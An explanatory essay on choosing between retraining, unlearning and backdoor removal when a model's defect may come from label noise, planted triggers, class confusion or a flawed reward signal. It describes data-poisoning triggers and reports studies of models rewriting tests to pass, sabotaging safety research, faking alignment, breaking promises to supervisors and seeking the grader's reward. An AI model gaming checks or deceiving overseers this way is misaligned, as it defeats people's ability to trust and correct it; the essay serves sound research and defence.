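# Choosing how to repair an AI model when the cause of its defect is uncertain

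## The decision: three possible causes and three kinds of repair

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training examples, so faulty examples can make the model faulty. Developers often discover the problem only after training, when people are already using the model. They can then train a new model on cleaned data, adjust the existing one so that the bad examples lose their effect, or search it for hidden behaviour that an attacker planted and remove it. Each repair works on some kinds of bad data and fails on others, so the right choice depends on the cause, which the developer may not know.

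Suppose a company has trained an image classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs to assign each picture to one of ten classes. Customers report wrong answers, so engineers check 5,000 randomly chosen training photographs by hand and find 50 with the wrong label. Some are cats labelled "dog". A few have a pale mark in the same corner. The rest have nothing obvious in common. All of this could be explained by tired annotators making mistakes or by someone deliberately tampering with the data.

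In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) treat it as realistic that, after an audit, a developer has a small sample of the bad data but does not know what kind of fault the model has. The developer would also rather update the model than withdraw it, because training was expensive and users depend on the service. The model's *defect* is its unwanted behaviour, and the *corrupted data* are all the training examples that cause it, including those nobody has found.

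### Three causes

*Noise* means scattered errors that share no pattern. To produce it in the laboratory, researchers pick training images at random and give each one a random wrong label. A large network copes with such examples by memorising them. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a cat photograph with the label "chair". A model that trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair" for it, and a model that never saw it would not. A memorisation score that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020 puts a number on the difference:

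$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the photograph, $y_i$ is its label in the training data, $f$ is the trained model, and the probabilities reflect chance variation between training runs. If 95% of the models trained on the photograph label it "chair" and 1% of the models trained without it do, the score is 0.94. One such error does little harm to the model's performance on other photographs, but a large number of them will lower overall accuracy.

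A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. In an example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), an attacker adds a red square to a small fraction of the training images and labels them all "dog". The trained model recognises a horse correctly, but answers "dog" if someone adds the square to the picture. An owner who tests the model on ordinary photographs will see nothing wrong. The trigger can be very small. Goel and colleagues whitened 0.3% of an image's pixels, or about three pixels in a 32-by-32 image, in the bottom-right corner and relabelled every marked image as class zero.

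A *learned concept* is a general pattern that the model has learned and applies to new inputs. It may come from systematic mislabelling or from the training signal, which is the score or reward used to steer training. Goel and colleagues produced one by swapping the labels on half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Models trained on such data tend to confuse cats and dogs in new images. This can happen with any picture in either class, without a special mark to trigger it.

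### Accident or attack is a separate question

It is tempting to sort the causes by blame, with noise and confusion as accidents and backdoors as attacks. Real datasets do not divide so neatly. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, worked with ecologists to check 13,450 wildlife pictures from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They found wrong labels on 12% of the pictures, and on more than 90% in some classes. Many of the classes were ill-defined or overlapped. Errors that pile up in particular classes have a structure, and nobody had to plant them. (The pictures came from the part of ImageNet that developers use for testing, so the figures describe how annotation goes wrong and do not measure what any model learned from it.)

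Sabotage can also produce the same structure. Goel and colleagues point out that a swap between two classes may come from a misread annotation guideline or from an adversary who controls only the labels. They cite a result that random label flipping lowers the accuracy of the best possible classifier most when it is confined to a single pair of classes, which gives such an adversary a reason to concentrate on two.

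Triggers can also arise without an attacker. Some ImageNet photographs contain watermarks in Chinese characters, and earlier researchers had noticed that these push networks towards the answer "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random seven-character strings to 998 images and measured how well each output class of 20 popular networks distinguished the marked copies from the originals. The classes "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also reacted to the characters, and in GoogLeNet as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes did. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ImageNet classifier towards the answer "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports counterparts of several planted triggers in downloaded models whose training data contained no poisoned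 samples.

A trigger has no special status inside the network, either. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) remarks that the concept of a poison trigger is, informally speaking, no different from that of a stop sign. Backdoors and learned concepts therefore differ partly in degree, and a repair has to deal with the pattern, whoever put it there. The pattern's origin matters more after the repair, because a saboteur can return with a new trigger designed to survive the same repair.

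### How much the audit found, and how alike the bad examples are

Most of the evidence on repairs can be organised by two quantities, which depend on how the training data is divided. The *forget set* holds the corrupted examples that someone has found, and the *retain set* holds everything else. One quantity, the *discovery rate*, is the share of the corrupted data in the forget set.

The company's forget set has 50 photographs. The engineers checked a random tenth of the data, so they can expect about 500 corrupted photographs in all. That means they have found roughly 10% of them, and about 450 are still in the retain set. This estimate assumes that the engineers recognise every corrupted photograph they look at, which may be optimistic. An auditor who checks only labels, for example, would miss the pictures that Khaddaj and colleagues doctored. They pasted hats onto cat pictures and kept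 the correct label "cat", and the hats then worked as a trigger that skewed the model's answers on other pictures towards "cat".

A low discovery rate changes what the repair has to achieve. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two aims that most of the literature conflates. "Untraining" undoes the effect of the given examples, while "unlearning", as they would use the word, removes the whole behaviour that those examples represent. The two aims coincide when the forget set contains every corrupted example. When it contains only 50 out of 500, untraining would not remove the behaviour, because a model that had never seen those 50 photographs would still have learned it from the other 450. Triantafillou and colleagues count the removal of known mislabelled points as untraining, and the erasure of backdoors and of partly found corruption as unlearning.

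*Statistical regularity* is the extent to which the corrupted examples share a common pattern. The idea goes back to *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which explains it with English verbs. Nobody can work out "went" from "go", so a learner has to memorise it. "Sing" and "ring" share a small pattern ("sang", "rang"), and "kissed" follows a rule that extends to verbs the learner has never seen. Random label swaps resemble "went", a trigger resembles the "-ed" rule, and the confusion of cats with dogs lies in between.

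Jiang and colleagues turn this into a *consistency score*. They hold out one example, train many models on random subsets of the remaining data, and record how often the models give the held-out example its label:

$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_n\,\mathbb{E}_{D:\,|D|=n}\big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\}) = y\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a random training set of size $n$, and the outer average runs over different sizes. Schoepf and colleagues propose applying the score to the corrupted examples alone. If the held-out image carries a trigger, models trained on other triggered images, which contain the same patch, will still assign it to class zero, so the score is high. The score is low for a randomly mislabelled image because the other errors don't help a model predict its assigned label. Mislabelled cats, for example, share only the features that cats share in general.

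A developer can rarely calculate any of this for a real defect. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks for each subset size they examined on CIFAR-10. The version for corrupted data also needs a list of the corrupted data, which an audit fails to deliver. So the developer has to guess at regularity from the forget set.

### Three repairs

*Retraining* discards the model and trains a new one from scratch on the retain set. It needs the original data, the computing budget and a nearly complete forget set. If corrupted examples stay in the retain set, the new model can learn the same defect.

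*Unlearning*, in the usual broad sense, changes the trained model to remove the effect of chosen training data without retraining from scratch. Some methods continue training on the retain set, some push the model away from its answers on the forget set, and others weaken the internal weights that matter most to the forget set. All of them need at least some identified examples that fairly represent the corruption, or a clean retain set to train on. Unlearning is attractive because it can be much faster than retraining. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (de Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) reports that, on a collection of 310,009 food photographs, retraining took 422 minutes and one of the unlearning methods took 41.

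*Backdoor removal* can begin with the model itself and needs no list of bad examples. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which the defender searches, for each class, for the smallest change to an input that makes the model answer with that class. A suspiciously small change suggests a trigger, so the defender prunes the neurons that respond to it and trains the network a little further. The search has to assume something about the trigger, usually that it is compact and the same on every image, so a trigger that varies between images can defeat it.

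### States, actions and scores

In decision theory, the possible causes are *states*, which the developer neither controls nor observes, and the repairs are *actions*. Each of the nine pairs of an action $a$ and a state $s$ has a *score* $u(a,s)$, which measures how good the model is if the developer chooses $a$ and the true cause is $s$.

A useful score has to capture two things. *Healing* is accuracy on the corrupted inputs, judged by their correct labels. *Utility* is accuracy on clean test inputs. Schoepf and colleagues multiply them:

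$$u(a,s) = \text{healing} \times \text{utility}$$

Their unrepaired networks show why utility alone is misleading. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of three ways (random label swaps, a two-class confusion and a trigger) and trained a standard network on the result. Averaged over the three corruptions, utility was 91%, so the network looks healthy on a clean test set, but healing was 15% and the product of the two was about 14%.

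Healing is also stricter than the usual measure in backdoor research, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If a repair changes the model's answer for the horse with the red square from "dog" to "truck", the attack success rate falls, but healing does not improve because the answer is still wrong.

The nine scores apply to only one discovery rate and have to be recalculated for another. The product ignores the cost of the repair, and it penalises equal proportional losses of healing and utility equally, which may not suit a company that fears an attacker more than a small drop in accuracy. The notation also leaves out datasets that contain two of the causes at once. The most awkward gap is that, as Goel and colleagues note, the developer often cannot measure healing because nobody has the correct labels. Known values of healing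 come mostly from experiments in which the researchers corrupted the data themselves, so for a developer with a real defect, $u(a,s)$ is a forecast from those experiments.

The cause matters to the choice of repair unless one repair scores highest in every state, and most results so far suggest that none does. Goel and colleagues tried five repairs, including retraining, and none dealt well with both the trigger and the cat–dog confusion when the forget set held 80% or less of the corrupted data. Schoepf and colleagues compared earlier unlearning methods across their three kinds of corruption at ten discovery rates. Each method succeeded in part of that range and failed badly in the rest, and they call such methods "risky to use in practice when the task specification is not known". They designed their own method, REM, to cover the whole range.

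Finding all the bad data does not remove the difficulty either. De Santana and Cordeiro replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with arbitrarily labelled pictures that belonged to none of the ten classes. A network trained on the mixture scored 95.1% on clean test images. When they removed every stray picture and retrained, accuracy fell to 91.0%. They attribute the drop to the smaller training set and to the loss of real images that had still helped the network learn visual features. Judged by test accuracy, leaving the model alone would have been better.

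## Retraining, and two ways it brings the defect back

Retraining is the easiest repair to reason about. If the forget set contains every corrupted example, a model trained from random weights on only the retain set has not been trained on any of them, so they cannot have influenced it. This holds whether the examples carried a trigger or just had careless labels, so the developer does not need to know which.

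Researchers who study unlearning have therefore long treated retraining as the gold standard that faster methods should try to match. Much of their work grew out of privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data, so the company knows exactly which records to remove. Goel and colleagues describe unlearning for privacy as essentially a computational problem, because everyone agrees what the right model would be and the difficulty is getting close to it with less computation.

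Retraining also avoids a tuning problem. Some unlearning methods have settings that control how strongly they counteract the influence of the forget set, and a poor choice can leave the defect in place or damage the rest of the model. Choosing well requires a way to measure how well the defect has been repaired, which the developer often lacks. Goel and colleagues reused the settings of the original run when they retrained.

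The drawback of retraining is the time and computing it takes. In one study, using a single graphics card, retraining an image classifier from scratch took about 50 minutes on average, continuing to train the existing one on the retain set took 11 minutes, and the fastest unlearning method tested took less than 2 minutes. Fifty minutes is manageable, but the developer of a large language model would have to repeat its entire training, and do so again if another batch of bad data turned up.

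The guarantee also holds only if the forget set is complete and the defect came from examples someone can delete. If either condition fails, the developer can do the full retraining and still get the defect back.

### An incomplete forget set

Goel and colleagues state the problem of partial discovery formally. They write $S_{tr}$ for the training data, $S_m$ for the corrupted examples in it and $S_f$ for the forget set. The discovery rate is then

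$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

A repair $U$ takes the trained model, the training data and the forget set, and returns a new model $M_u$. The *affected domain* $D_m$ consists of the inputs on which the defect shows. For a backdoor, it contains every input with the trigger. For a confusion between cats and dogs, it contains every picture of either animal. A good repair raises two accuracies:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(U,\alpha) = \Pr[M_u(x)=y \mid x \in D_m]$$

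$$\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}}(U,\alpha) = \Pr[M_u(x)=y \mid x \notin D_m]$$

Here $x$ is a new input and $y$ is its correct label. The two quantities correspond to healing and utility. If $A$ is the original training procedure, retraining produces the model $A(S_{tr} \setminus S_f)$, while the ideal model is $A(S_{tr} \setminus S_m)$. These models coincide only when $\alpha = 1$. Goel and colleagues suggest rating a repair by the smallest $\alpha$ at which its healing reaches, say, 90% of the ideal model's. A repair that reaches this level at $\alpha = 0.1$ needs only a modest audit.

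They assume the forget set is a random sample of the corrupted data. This holds for the company with the 50,000 photographs as long as its engineers spot every kind of corruption equally well.

For the poisoning test, Goel and colleagues put the white corner patch on 500 training images (1%) in each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For the class-confusion test, they used the cat–dog swap in CIFAR-10, which changed 10% of the labels, and a similar swap between maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100, which changed 1%. They then gave each repair method 10% to 100% of the corrupted examples, in steps of ten percentage points, and ran everything with three random seeds.

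In the trigger case, retraining did not help when the developer knew of less than 80% of the corrupted images, and knowing of 80% was still not enough. At 80%, 100 triggered images remain in a training set of 49,600, which is practically the set an attacker would create by poisoning 100 images at the start. Goel and colleagues also ran that smaller attack, on 0.2% of the data, and report similar trends. So retraining on what is left after a good but imperfect audit amounts to a smaller attack that still brings the defect back.

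A developer could easily miss that the trigger still works after retraining, because the new model looks slightly better than the old one on an ordinary test set whether or not it does. Averaged over all the discovery rates, retraining raised the poisoned CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on pictures without the trigger from 90.5% to about 91.3%.

With class confusion, by contrast, healing improved steadily as the discovery rate rose, so a half-complete forget set gave a partial repair. Models trained with far fewer swapped labels showed no clear damage on new pictures of the two classes, although they still gave the wrong answer for the training pictures whose labels had changed. A small amount of confusion seems to act much like noise.

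Retraining to remove poisoning also did poorly on PCam until the forget set contained most of the corrupted images. PCam is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue in which the model has to recognise cancer that has spread. Schoepf and colleagues found that when only some of the corrupted images have been identified, the performance of retraining drops more sharply the more regular the corruption is. This evidence all comes from image classifiers and simple, artificial corruptions. An attacker who knew the developer would retrain could presumably do more damage.

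### Why a few triggered examples are enough

Suppose that 100 triggered pictures stay in the retain set, all labelled "class zero". Their subjects vary, including a frog, a truck and a ship, so the patch predicts the label consistently and the subjects don't. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and each of the 100 pictures pushes the weights towards connecting the patch with class zero. These pushes add up because they are all in the same direction.

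The clean pictures do not contain the patch, so the network can learn to connect the patch with class zero without getting any of them wrong. It then applies that connection to every picture with the patch, including pictures it has never seen. Deleting 400 of the original 500 triggered pictures makes the training updates that teach the connection less frequent, but the patch still predicts class zero without exception in the remaining data.

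Suppose instead that the 100 leftovers are random labelling errors, such as a frog labelled "ship" and a truck labelled "cat". These examples push the weights in unrelated directions, and thousands of correctly labelled frogs and trucks push the other way, so the network can only memorise the errors. As Schoepf and colleagues explain, the model learns the wrong labels for these leftovers, but the damage does not spread to other examples.

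The confusion of cats with dogs lies in between, and simple counting shows why it heals gradually. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 cats in its training data, of which 2,500 carry the label "dog" after the swap. If the developer finds and deletes a share $\alpha$ of the swapped pictures, the share of the remaining cats with the wrong label is

$$\frac{2500(1-\alpha)}{2500 + 2500(1-\alpha)} = \frac{1-\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

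At a discovery rate of 10%, this is 47%, so the network has almost no basis for choosing "cat" over "dog". At a rate of 80%, it is 17%, and a network that gives the most common answer will be right about most cats. The table shows the same calculation for all three causes. The figures for random errors are based on 500 of 50,000 labels being wrong at the start, as in the company's case.

| Discovery rate | Pictures with the patch that are labelled class zero | Cats labelled "dog" | All pictures with a random wrong label |
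|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 100% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 100% | 5% | 0.05% |

The calculation leaves out how many examples a network needs to learn a pattern. With only one or two triggered pictures left, the network might memorise each one without connecting the patch to class zero. There must be a threshold, because finding all the corrupted data does remove the backdoor. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, it was somewhere between none and a fifth of the corrupted data remaining.

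Evidence from language models suggests that the threshold is a number of examples rather than a share of the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. If leftovers behave like newly planted poison, the developer should care about how many corrupted examples remain. An attacker who planted enough documents would then still have a working backdoor after the developer found and removed 99% of them, and mixing in more clean data would not dilute it.

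If the pale mark in some of the company's photographs is a trigger and most of the undiscovered corrupted photographs carry it, retraining now would leave hundreds of them in place and produce a model with the same backdoor. Even if the engineers checked the other 45,000 photographs by hand, overlooking one corrupted photograph in five would mean they found only 80% of them, which was not enough for Goel and colleagues. If the corrupted photographs are random errors, retraining is safe but achieves very little, because it removes only the 50 that the engineers have found.

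The engineers might use the photographs they have found to search for the rest. Goel and colleagues explain that this should work when the forget set is large, the inputs are simple and the corruption is easy to recognise. Their own setting was less favourable, with at most 500 known examples, each a picture made up of 3,072 numbers. Results in learning theory suggest that the search may be impossible when the forget set is small and the corruption is well hidden. Goel and colleagues conclude that the problem is partly statistical, and that faster computing does not solve that part. Several newer methods try to repair the model without finding the rest of the corrupted data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports success with 10% of it.

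### A defect that comes from the training signal

So far, the defect has come from examples that someone could, in principle, delete. Many language models also go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives top scores to attempts that did not do the task, the model can learn to get those scores without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

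The developer then has nothing useful to put in a forget set. The model wrote the attempts during training, and the fault lies in the grader that scored them. Deleting the transcripts in which the model cheated would not help, because a new run with the same grader can produce more.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task, *Countdown-Code*, in which the same misbehaviour can come from bad examples or from the signal. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checks the answer in another. It can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle, make the puzzle easier or rewrite the test so it always passes. The grader checks only whether the test passes. The researchers separately recorded whether the answer was right, but didn't use this in training.

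Eight models first went straight into reinforcement learning. Six got better at the puzzle, and two learned to cheat. One of those two, Qwen2.5-3B, ended up cheating on about 60% of the problems. It had been shown no examples of cheating, so training against the flawed grader was enough to produce it.

The researchers then took models that had stayed honest and fine-tuned them on 15,599 worked solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. During the reinforcement learning that followed, most of the larger models began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of the problems. When the researchers removed the cheats from the worked solutions and repeated both stages, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated. It solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly,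 the best result of any condition they tried.

Retraining Qwen2.5-7B with a complete forget set worked, although the loophole in the grader was still open. Retraining could not have worked for Qwen2.5-3B, because there were no bad examples to remove. A developer who saw only the finished models would find a similar defect in both, and would need to know its cause to predict whether retraining would fix it.

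Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats among 2,000 worked solutions. Three small models started cheating sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. The researchers take this as a sign that the share matters, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number needed was nearly constant. But because the total was fixed, the number of cheats rose with the share, from 100 to 400, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

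### Training before, during and after the flawed run

Learning to cheat on tests can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in coding environments also became willing to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' aims. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect in a smaller setting and tested what prevents it.

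Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that honest solutions would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. The instructions hinted at these tricks, and in the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time. The researchers then measured misbehaviour outside the programming problems. An automated auditor held conversations designed to provoke it, one scenario gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, and another gave it a reason to frame a colleague for breaking the law. The average of these results, used as a misalignment score, rose as the model learned to cheat and did not rise in the same way in runs where it never learned to.

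Changing the signal largely solved the problem. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in the environment before training, the model did not learn to cheat and its misalignment score stayed low. They also tried a technique called *inoculation prompting*, in which they kept the loopholes but added a sentence to the instructions saying that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still cheated, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

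Preparing the model beforehand did much worse. The researchers wrote about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and trained the model on them before the flawed run. When questioned, the model seemed to have accepted the idea, even under pressure. After reinforcement learning, though, its misalignment scores were worse, at 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

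In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) prepared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b more fully by training it to follow a written constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation. They then ran reinforcement learning in coding environments with loopholes. An unprepared model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on new problems whose tests contradict the task. The prepared models also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for obeying the constitution during the run. Some of the preparation's effect survived, since these models still cheated less on simple writing tasks that looked nothing like the coding environments.

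In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests only when the requests were phrased as maths problems. The share of such requests that the unprepared model answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. The share rose more slowly in prepared models, reaching 60% halfway through the full run, but they had nearly caught up by the end. The maths format is in effect a trigger, so a flawed reward signal can also plant a backdoor, and searching the training files for corrupted examples would not explain it.

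These results suggest that retraining from a new starting model offers little protection if the developer reuses the old training signal.

Adding a round of good training to the faulty model can also leave some of the defect in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which caused it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The harmful answers almost disappeared on the standard questions, but they were ten times as common when the researchers asked the model to write its answers inside a template that resembled code. The rate was still only 0.41%, but the original GPT-4o had given no harmful answers. Because this defect came from bad examples and not from a reward, the result is indirect evidence about reward hacking. However, Dubiński and colleagues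 note that MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar dependence on context after applying safety training based on human feedback to a model that had learned to cheat.

Inoculation prompting has a related weakness. In several experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the inoculating instruction became a trigger, so that a model behaved well without the instruction but misbehaved when it was restored. The effect was weaker but still present when the model had generated its own training examples, as it does in reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny also mention a team at the UK AI Security Institute that measured no benefit from inoculation in the models it tested. Closing the loopholes is the better-supported change, because the model then has no cheating to learn from.

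Closing loopholes in training environments takes a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run whose developers checked the environments beforehand and still made 305 corrections to 114 of them during the run. One environment revealed the names of the hidden tests in its feedback, and another contained the correct solution in its file history. The developers found many of the faults only because the increasingly capable model was trying to maximise its score. Loopholes can therefore keep surfacing during training, and a single exploitable one may be enough to teach a model to cheat.

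### When the model pursues the score itself

A model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning a list of tricks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

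Their method changes what the model believes about the grader and watches whether its behaviour follows. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of artificial documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as double quotation marks in code, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature, $G$ stands for the grader and $D$ for the developer, the measure is

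$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The documents have to include both preferences. In early trials, models that learned only one party's preference assumed the others shared it, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided with the grader more strongly against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The copies' behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

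The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. A copy of o3 from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

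Training on flawed rewards seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tests by editing them. On one feature of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. Since the documents did not mention test-editing, Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader as well as their particular tricks.

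The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked, so finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that it did not learn what the documents said. The comparison between early and late copies is more convincing than any single figure, because both copies learned from the same documents.

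Reward-seeking is harder for a developer to fix than ordinary reward hacking. The usual remedy for a model that relies on the wrong cue is to add training cases in which the cue gives the wrong answer. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward also gets full marks in the new cases, which leaves training nothing to correct. Improving the grader may only teach the existing model what the new grader rewards. As preliminary support, they cite earlier work in which anti-scheming training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

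This argument favours restarting from a model that has not been through the flawed run, rather than training the faulty one further. Nobody has shown that the new model would be free of reward-seeking, though. Jose and Stastny found that a run with closed loopholes did not produce broad misalignment, but they did not measure whether the model had begun to aim at the score. If almost any grader rewards aiming at the score, as Højmark and colleagues expect, even a well-built signal could produce some reward-seeking.

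### When retraining is the right choice

The case for retraining is strongest when the developer can trace the corrupted examples to a source. If they all came from one annotator or one website, the developer can delete everything from that source without judging each example, and the discovery rate is close to 100%. This also removes some good data, which matters little if the source supplied 1% of the dataset but a lot if it supplied most of it. A visible trigger can also help, because once the engineers are confident that the pale mark is the problem, a program can search all 50,000 photographs for it much more reliably than people can.

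When the errors are random, the discovery rate affects whether retraining is worth the money more than whether it is safe. Retraining will not revive a hidden behaviour in this case, but it corrects only the errors the developer has found, so it is worthwhile when there are many errors and the audit has caught most of them. When the defect is a confusion between classes, the benefit grows with each example found, and a developer who can correct the labels should correct them and keep the pictures in the training data.

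When the defect comes from the training signal, the developer has to correct the signal before retraining. The new run should start from a model that was not trained on the flawed signal. This may be an earlier saved version, which can take far less compute than retraining from random weights. The developer also needs a way to check for loopholes during the run, since the audit beforehand will probably miss some.

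In every case the developer needs to test the affected behaviour itself. The company cannot do this yet, because it does not know whether the pale mark does anything.

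## Unlearning methods and the kinds of corruption they fit

Unlearning is faster than retraining and can also work better when the forget set is incomplete. The corrupted examples missing from the forget set are still in the retain set, and a method that never trains on the retain set cannot relearn the defect from them. In tests by Goel and colleagues, Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a trigger when given only 10% of the triggered images, while retraining failed even when given 80%.

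An unlearning method's success with one cause is weak evidence that it will work on the others, and the main reason seems to be where the network stores the corruption. A trigger amounts to a single rule, which a few weights can hold. A network has to memorise random labelling errors one by one, and they end up scattered across many weights. The confusion of cats with dogs probably involves weights that the network also needs to tell the two animals apart.

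### Pushing the model away from its wrong answers

Ordinary training lowers the model's *loss*, a number that grows as its answers move away from the labels. Each step finds the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. *Gradient ascent* follows the gradient uphill, but only for the forget set. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_f$ for the average loss on the forget set and $\eta$ for the size of a step, the update is

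$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_f(\theta)$$

The model gradually stops giving the labels in the forget set. The method does not use the retain set, and Schoepf and colleagues measured its running time at 0.2% of the original training time.

Gradient ascent suits triggers because every step weakens the same connection between the patch and class zero, which also helps with triggered pictures that nobody has found. Random errors share no such connection, so those outside the forget set remain. Schoepf and colleagues also suspect that random errors occupy so many weights that erasing them with gradient ascent harms the rest of the model.

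The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it long after the defect has gone and ruin the model. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), developed for language models, reduces this danger by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original. The updates get smaller as the model's answers on the forget set move away from the copy's. NPO still trains the model only to avoid an answer, and it has no stage that restores lost accuracy.

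### Protecting the model with the retain set

SCRUB tries to prevent the damage by using the retain set. It freezes the original model as a "teacher" and trains a "student", which starts out identical, to agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the quantity that the student minimises as

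$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) + \ell\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each class, KL measures how far apart they are, and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. In practice, SCRUB alternates between the two sets.

This arrangement needs a complete or nearly complete forget set. If triggered pictures remain in the retain set, training on them restores the backdoor, as it does in retraining, while the updates on the forget set work to remove it. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) attributes SCRUB's failure when only some of the triggered pictures have been found to this alternation. Random errors left in the retain set again do less harm.

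A related method, Bad Teacher, uses the original model as the teacher for the retain set and an untrained network as the teacher for the forget set. Besides sharing SCRUB's weakness, it trains the model to copy random answers, which Schoepf and colleagues point out is unlikely to lead the model to the correct label. The method can therefore erase the wrong answer without teaching the correct one.

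### Shrinking the weights behind a trigger

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no further training. It looks for weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, and shrinks them. The importance of a weight is the average squared sensitivity of the loss to that weight. If weight $\theta_i$ has importance $I_{f,i}$ for the forget set and $I_{tr,i}$ for all the training data, SSD applies

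$$\theta_i \leftarrow \beta_i\theta_i \quad \text{if } I_{f,i} > \alpha I_{tr,i}, \qquad \beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda I_{tr,i}}{I_{f,i}},\,1\right)$$

and leaves every other weight alone. The developer chooses $\alpha$, which sets how unusual a weight must be before SSD shrinks it, and $\lambda$, which sets how much it shrinks.

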